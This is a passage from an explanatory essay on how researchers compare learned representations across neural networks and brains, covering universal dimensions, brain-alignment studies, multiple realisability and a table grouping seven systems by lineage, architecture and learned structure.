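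The RSA scores that Koepke and colleagues reported also have a gap, between about 0.64 for language models paired with DINOv2 and at least 0.92 for pairs of language models. However, this gap may exist only among the models that researchers happened to test. Someone could train a model on a mixture of pictures and text that scored 0.8 with both DINOv2 and the language models. Chemical elements don't allow such intermediate cases, because an atom can't have a fractional number of protons.

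A sudden change in what similarity predicts would also give a boundary. Suppose that attacks designed for one image model fooled another 5% of the time when the models' similarity score was below 0.5, and 60% of the time when it was above. The cut-off of 0.5 would then mark a real difference. Li and colleagues found that attacks were more likely to work on similar models, but that general tendency doesn't identify a cut-off.

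Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, treat the boundary as something researchers still have to find. In biology, an organism's umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems have similar representations to the extent that they develop under similar constraints. For a neural network, these constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

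Most comparisons have used networks that learned from photographs people took of human surroundings, often sorted into categories that people had named. The high similarity among these networks may therefore reflect a narrow choice of networks. To find the edge of the group, researchers would have to train networks on much more varied material, such as smells or the echoes that bats use, and see where the similarity stops.

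Bosch and colleagues also show that one set of simulated results can be read in two ways. The good systems may form a single group, with everything outside it a failed attempt to represent the world, or they may form several groups, each suited to its own circumstances. The researchers favour the second reading because differences between species are often useful rather than random. For example, the Bogong moth has neurons that serve as a star compass, and the mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor, while humans have three.

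The evidence from networks is less clear. Bosch and colleagues count differences between networks with different random starting weights among the systematic differences that support their view. But networks that differ only in this way develop under the same constraints, so the constraints can't explain why they differ. Testing the hypothesis also requires a way to measure how far two systems' constraints overlap before comparing their representations. Otherwise, a researcher could always explain a match or mismatch by finding some constraint that the systems share or some difference between them.

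Even a clear boundary might hold for only one kind of similarity. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds: networks can produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, fall in the same group by their outputs but in different groups by their steps. Gurnee and colleagues also note that each kind of similarity is usually a matter of degree.

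### Dimensions shared by networks and people

A property that each member has on its own would avoid the conflict among A, B and C, because if all three have it, then A and C share it. Researchers have looked for such properties by breaking representations into dimensions. A dimension gives each picture a single number, such as a rating of how strongly it suggests food.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applied this approach to 162 vision models. Many dimensions recurred across models, especially those that people could interpret and that separated object categories. But none recurred perfectly, so none could serve as a strict test of membership. Model-specific dimensions mostly concerned simpler visual properties, and they contributed as much as the recurring ones to how each model arranged its images.

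The Taskonomy networks, each trained on a single visual task, had dimensions that were uniformly less universal than those of the other models. That could be an edge of the group. Within the family, though, networks trained on tasks involving meaning had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry, which looks more like a gradual change than a sharp boundary.

The group may also extend beyond AI. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared the dimensions of vision networks with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. The dimensions were each network's principal components, the separate directions along which its activations vary. For each dimension, they measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it, and they defined its universality as the median result across all the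 other networks. They calculated its similarity to the brain in the same way, using activity in the visual cortex.

Most dimensions had a universality near 0, but the scores ranged up to 1, with many in between. The more universal dimensions were generally more predictable from brain activity. Dimensions that account for more of a network's variation tend to be more universal, so the last column of the table shows the correlation after controlling for that.

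| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, without training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The untrained networks have the highest correlations, so a high correlation alone isn't evidence of learning. The better evidence is that the most universal dimensions of trained networks matched the brain much more closely than those of untrained networks. In a late layer of the trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions also grouped pictures by subject, such as food, sports and animals. Their RSA score with the meanings of the pictures' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks.

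When Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, the network's RSA score with the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. A group defined by these few dimensions would include the human visual cortex along with the networks, at least as measured by RSA.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) depends mostly on the dimensions with the most variation. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that people share far more dimensions than these, including many with very little variation, and that methods limited to the prominent ones miss most of what the visual cortex encodes about a scene. A network could therefore match the brain on a few dimensions and still lack most of those that people share.

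Universality also depends on which networks the researchers include. Chen and Bonner note that if they trained a set of networks to count the red pixels in a picture, the number of red pixels would be highly universal within that set. That number would have little to do with ordinary networks or brains. Researchers have to choose the group before calculating universality scores, so the scores can't define it.

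Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a way to choose sentences and pictures by how much models agreed on them, and used these to study the match between models and brains. They conclude that networks match brains because high-performing networks and brains have converged on the same representations. Another possibility is that some sentences and pictures are easier to tell apart, so any competent system, artificial or biological, would arrange them in much the same way.

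### What makes a network more like a brain

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch so that they could vary size, training and data separately. They compared the networks with two sets of brain recordings, one that shows where activity occurs and one that shows when. The comparison looks for the table of weights W that minimises

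‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X contains the network's activations for a set of pictures, and Y contains the brain's responses to the same pictures. The second term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. The researchers then predict responses to new pictures. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the encoding score.

Training had the largest effect, raising the average score across the brain from 0.03 to 0.09. About a third of the final score therefore came from the untrained design and the pictures. Both averages are low partly because they include regions that have little to do with vision. The best-predicted spot reached 0.45.

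Size mattered much less. In a comparison of four sizes, a roughly fiftyfold increase in the number of weights raised the score from 0.096 to 0.107. The gain in score was statistically reliable and occurred mainly in higher brain regions, but it is too small to justify putting large and small networks in different groups.

Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on ten million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. Training made all three more like the brain, although no photographer had framed the satellite images. This is some evidence against the suggestion that networks resemble one another only because they learn from human photographs. However, the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest. The other two may have scored lower partly because the people in the scanners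 were also looking at everyday photographs, which were unfamiliar to those networks.

The networks and the brain also had a similar order of processing. Early layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses, and late layers its latest, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation with location in the brain was weaker, at about 0.4. During training, the networks came to resemble the early visual regions first and the prefrontal cortex last. The regions they took longest to match are the ones that grow most between infancy and adulthood. All eight networks belong to one family, so networks with other designs might not show the same order.

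For language, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies published between 2023 and 2025. They reasoned that if better models approach a true representation of the world, and the brain has one too, then better models should match the brain more closely. They conclude that the studies generally support this, but some of the results they report point the other way:

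- One study found that the match with the brain rises with the logarithm of model size. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.
- Models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.
- One study of 25 models found that training them to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6%. A study that controlled for size found no significant benefit.

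The result for untrained models is the most serious problem for the conclusion. A wider model gives the formula more numbers to combine, so it can fit brain responses better without learning anything more brain-like.

### Predicting a brain without working like one

A network's activations can predict brain activity whenever both contain information about the same thing, even if the network doesn't work like a brain, just as a rain gauge can predict how many people in a street are carrying umbrellas. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute how far representations in networks and brains correspond.

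Two systems that rely on different cues can match because those cues occur together, as with the shape and colour networks that Smith and colleagues trained. Bosch and colleagues note that most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture than people do, while people rely more on overall shape. Most photographs of an elephant show both its wrinkled grey skin and its outline, so a network that relies on the skin could predict the brain activity of a person who relies on the outline.

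How similar a network appears to the brain also depends on which is used to predict the other. Raugel and colleagues predicted brain activity from networks, which tests how much of that activity a network can account for. A network could score well on this test even if thousands of its dimensions had no counterpart in the brain. Chen and Bonner predicted networks' dimensions from brain activity and found that most had no such counterpart.

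Bosch and colleagues report that networks with very different designs and training now predict brain activity about equally well, particularly when the formula used to make the predictions is flexible. Such a test can't sort these networks into groups. But the researchers also report that recent models rarely predict brain activity as accurately as the agreement between people's brains would allow. This shortfall might mark a boundary between people and networks if it persists as networks improve.

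### One function in different materials

One reason to exclude brains from the group could be that they are made of cells. Philosophers have long discussed whether such a difference matters. Their debate concerns multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state or process can occur in different physical systems. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare the mind to chess. People can play with plastic pieces, coconuts in the sand or icons on a screen, because a piece is a pawn by virtue of how it may move, not what it is made of.

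McGrath and Russin consider deep neural networks the most plausible artificial systems so far to share human capacities such as recognising objects and processing language. They don't claim to have shown that any particular network has one of these capacities in the relevant sense, which would take more technical and philosophical work. Matching human performance is not enough, since a network could sort photographs equally well by relying on texture.

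McGrath and Russin also use their argument against the view that creatures with the same mental state must have the same brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale defended this view in 1999 by noting that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by their function. McGrath and Russin reply that if function alone defined a brain area, an artificial network could have a prefrontal cortex. Brain areas would then be as independent of their material as mental states were supposed to be.

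Whether a group based on learned structure includes brains depends on how brains and networks do the same job. If they recognise objects using different structures, the same function is realised in two ways, and the group may exclude brains. If they use the same structure, it exists in two materials, and the group includes brains. Excluding brains anyway would mean grouping systems by material or origin.

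For McGrath and Russin, physical details can still be evidence of function. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could guess from the matching shapes of the pieces in the front row that they all move alike, even though mismatched coconuts would work just as well as pieces. Similar representations can likewise be a clue to a shared function, though the function doesn't require them.

### Seven systems sorted in three ways

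The following seven systems show how much the boundaries depend on the method of grouping:

- Llama 2, a language model from Meta
- Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral
- a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for conversation
- Mamba, a state-space language model, which reads text by updating a running summary instead of using attention to compare the pieces of text with one another
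- DINOv2, Meta's image model
- a transformer with the design of Llama 2 but random, untrained weights
- the human visual system

Lineage and architecture are largely matters of public record. For learned structure, the last column shows which placements rest on measurements.

| System | Lineage | Architecture | Learned structure | Basis for the last placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 family | transformer | language group | measured, but the measures conflict |
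| Mistral 7B | separate | transformer | language group | measured, but the measures conflict |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | Llama 2 family | transformer | language group, very close to Llama 2 | measured |
| Mamba | separate | state-space | language group | guess |
| DINOv2 | separate | transformer | image group | measured |
| Untrained transformer | separate | transformer | none | definition |
| Human visual system | biological | brain | closest to the image group | partly measured, partly guess |

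Unrelated language models have matched closely on representational similarity analysis (RSA) but not on centered kernel alignment (CKA), so whether Llama 2 and Mistral 7B belong in the same group depends on the measure. A researcher who used only CKA would group Llama 2 with a model descended from it and leave Mistral 7B out, which is the same grouping as by lineage.

Mamba might belong in the group because it also learns by predicting text, but this is a guess. López-Cardona and colleagues cite a finding that the middle layers of both Mamba and transformer language models give more useful representations than the final layers. This shows that the quality of the representations changes from layer to layer in a similar way in both kinds of model, but not that both kinds arrange the same texts similarly.

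The untrained transformer falls outside every group because it hasn't learned anything. Similarity scores alone wouldn't reliably exclude it, since Usama and Chang found that untrained models can be more alike than trained ones. The criteria for membership therefore have to include where a structure came from as well as what it looks like.

The human visual system is the hardest to place. Its similarity scores with image models come from brain scans and fitted formulas, so they aren't comparable with the scores between two networks. Some of its regions may not be closest to the image group, since Chen and Bonner cite studies in which language models' representations of captions predicted activity in higher visual areas. Descent also doesn't determine what a person's visual system learns. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), a study of 394 twins,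 found that representations were less heritable than the layout of the brain.

Only Llama 2 and its descendant stay together whether models are grouped by lineage, architecture or learned structure. To test whether learned structure adds anything to the other two methods, researchers could compare Mamba and the untrained transformer with Llama 2, using the same texts and calibrated scores. If Mamba scored much higher than the untrained transformer, grouping by learned structure would put Llama 2 with a model of a different design and exclude one of the same design, which neither lineage nor architecture can do. If the untrained transformer scored as high as Mamba, the language group in the table would have little to do with learning.
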